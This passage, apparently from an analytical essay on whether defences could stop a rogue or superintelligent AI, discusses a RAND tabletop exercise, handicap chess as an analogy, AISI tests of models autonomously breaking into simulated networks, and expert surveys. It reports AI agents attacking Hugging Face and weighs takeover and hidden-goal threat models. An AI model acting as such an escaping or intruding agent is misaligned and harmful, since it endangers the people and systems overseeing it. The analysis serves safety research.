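| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
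| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Essential partner |

The players could not do all of these at once. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that it was a rogue AI and a 20% chance that it was terrorists. If they acted on the most likely explanation, they would have a 50% chance of being wrong, including a 30% chance of mobilising against China when they most needed its help against a rogue AI. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

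The scenario gave the answer after a week, but real officials might wait longer. In July 2026 OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, although it owned the computers the agents had started from.

The players also found they lacked much of what they needed. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the United States could shut down selected machines, or even shut machines down widely. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, but most of those people work for private companies. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. In the second turn every group wanted to counterattack, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data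 centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players wanted to ask citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. This is weak evidence that defence would fail, because in RAND's scenario the AI had already spread everywhere, and it made no moves in reply to the players. The players' confusion about whom to fight and what to switch off is better evidence, since a cleverer opponent would only make it worse. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they help. That would be closer to an experiment, especially if other groups played the same scenario without those capabilities.

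### Handicap chess

Chess provides measurements of how far superior skill can make up for weaker forces. Developers have adapted versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, to play without some of their pieces and to set problems for human opponents. A player who starts without a queen should lose if both sides play perfectly, but these versions can still win because people make mistakes.

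The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers, has organised or reported many of the games. He describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The table adds results from two reports by the Leela project. Each player gets about a minute for the whole game in bullet chess, a few minutes in blitz and at least 90 minutes in classical chess.

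| What the program gave up | Speed | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Program won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Program won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Program won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |
| Rook | Classical | 17 players, the strongest an international master | Program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Xiong won 20–14 |
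| Queen | Bullet | Nakamura | Drawn match |

Xiong's result came from a public challenge in March 2026, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points over 30 games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Xiong succeeded. He lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that earlier practice against a similar program had helped.

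Thinking time matters almost as much as the pieces. In November 2025 players met at a Jerusalem chess club for games at classical speed, mostly with an extra rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program performed there like a human player rated 2321. In blitz, giving the same handicap, it had performed like one rated 2909, which is higher than any human's classical rating. Chess ratings predict the average score of a player rated *R* against an opponent rated *Q*:

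expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*)/400))

A grandmaster rated 2600 who starts with an extra rook should therefore score about 83% in classical chess but only about 14% in blitz. These figures are rough, since the Jerusalem result rests on 31 games. The program played at blitz speed in both cases, so the difference comes from how long the human had to think. A superintelligence that thought much faster than people would in effect put them under the same kind of time pressure as in blitz.

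Even players with an extra rook also have little room for error. In Jerusalem, everyone who won with one had an accuracy of at least 97%, as judged by another chess program, and some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%.

These results suggest that the more intelligent side can lose, and that a large material advantage does not guarantee people's safety. They do not show which side would win a real conflict. Both chess players know the rules and see every piece, whereas an AI could hide its forces, invent new weapons or persuade some of the defenders to change sides. It could also gain resources, while a chess program that starts without a queen can recover one only by getting a pawn across the board. Xiong could lose a game and try again with a better plan, but people could not do that after a takeover.

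Some of the differences between chess and a real conflict favour people. Early on, humanity's advantage over an AI in one data centre might be far greater than a queen, and people could add to it. Defenders might also be content with a draw. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge could draw fairly easily, because the program would usually repeat moves when it was still far behind. But nobody knows how many soldiers, factories or data centres are worth a queen, so defenders cannot use chess to work out how large an advantage they need.

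### Today's AIs against simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests existing AIs by having them try to break into simulated computer networks without human help. In one test, The Last Ones, an AI must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The model also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three out of ten attempts. AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that attackers faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

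AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency. The network represents a company doing secret research and has stronger security than the earlier networks. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

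On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Its 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

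If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the network would have looked safe. The success rate rose from zero to 100% with one step up in the attacker's ability, so AISI could not have told from the earlier failures how close the next model was to succeeding. This is a measured example of what pessimists fear, that a defence will hold against one attacker and fail against the next.

The simulated company had no active defenders, however. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that software protected individual machines automatically, but no human or AI team responded to the attack. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, *d* is the chance that defenders catch the attacker after a failure and shut it down. Here it was zero by design, so the models could keep retrying after mistakes until the run ended. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards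 and one of Windows's main security features. A configuration error exposed internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of the models' reach, though the models still had no passwords.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools or a larger budget could improve the results.

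A test with defenders would measure whether people can notice an attack before it succeeds. If an attack takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a security team reviews its alerts once every 24 hours, there is a 36% chance that the attack starts and finishes between reviews. A team that reviewed its alerts every eight hours would always catch such an attack in progress, provided it recognised what it saw. But the fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes, and even that team would miss an attack of that length about a third of the time. AISI plans to isolate the next version of Zero Energy better and to start some attacks outside the network, and adding a security team would make the test more useful still.

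### Asking experts

Where experiments are impossible, researchers often ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes one that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 American experts judged 11 types of law and policy intended to give AI developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

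The experts were not optimistic about most of the proposed measures, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They preferred voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. They considered mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on who may develop AI the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

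This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty like the MIRI draft, but it has little bearing on whether a defence would work. The experts were judging what was desirable and politically possible in the United States, and a measure with no chance of passing Congress might still be effective if it became law. They also answered more than a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and some may have changed their minds since. The group may have grown more sceptical only because its members persuaded one another. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy is another reason for caution, because the people who made it had designed the network themselves and were still wrong within the year.

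Koçak and colleagues used expert opinion differently, to find out where people's arguments diverge. They used several language models to identify the conclusions and premises in what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones in pairs, looking for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all their others.

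| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists rarely disagree about whether extinction would be bad, and they disagree less about the present state of AI than the amount they discuss it would suggest. Most of their root disagreements are about how AI will develop and what will follow. The method cannot show who is right, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. Language models sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked.

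Koçak and colleagues hope that new evidence will settle disagreements about forecasts, and that research and critical tests will narrow disagreements about causes. This is only partly realistic for existential risk. Evidence about how fast AI improves arrives every few months, but only an actual attack by a superintelligence would decisively test whether humanity could recover from one.

### Different attackers in mind

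Barten remarks that people picture very different attackers, which may explain much of the dispute over defence. Some fear a single AI that takes over, while others fear many AIs or a gradual loss of human power. He suggests that people who agreed on one scenario might also agree on whether attackers or defenders would win.

The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy gives this some support. Koçak and colleagues list seven disagreements between them, four of which depend on a fifth, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If the two men agreed on that, five of the seven would disappear. This count doesn't measure how much each disagreement matters, and the other two, about whether people could recover from a failure, may matter most.

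Seth Herd's view that defensive technologies are a stopgap also fits, because an optimist thinking of AGI and a pessimist thinking of ASI could both accept it.

People can also disagree when they share a threat model. Barten and RAND's safeguards report both discuss a superintelligence but reach different conclusions about how well defences would work against it. Even if people agreed about each scenario, they could still disagree about which is most likely, and a government with a limited budget has to decide that too.

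The threat model also determines which tests are useful. For an AI of roughly human ability that has just escaped, AISI could run its simulations with a security team, and RAND could give its players the tools they lacked. Neither would reveal much about an AI that companies and armies had trusted for years, because it would already have access to their systems. A test for that case would have to check whether auditors can find a hidden goal deliberately trained into an AI. For a mature superintelligence, defenders can check their proofs and the physical limits they rely on, but they have no such AI to practise against.
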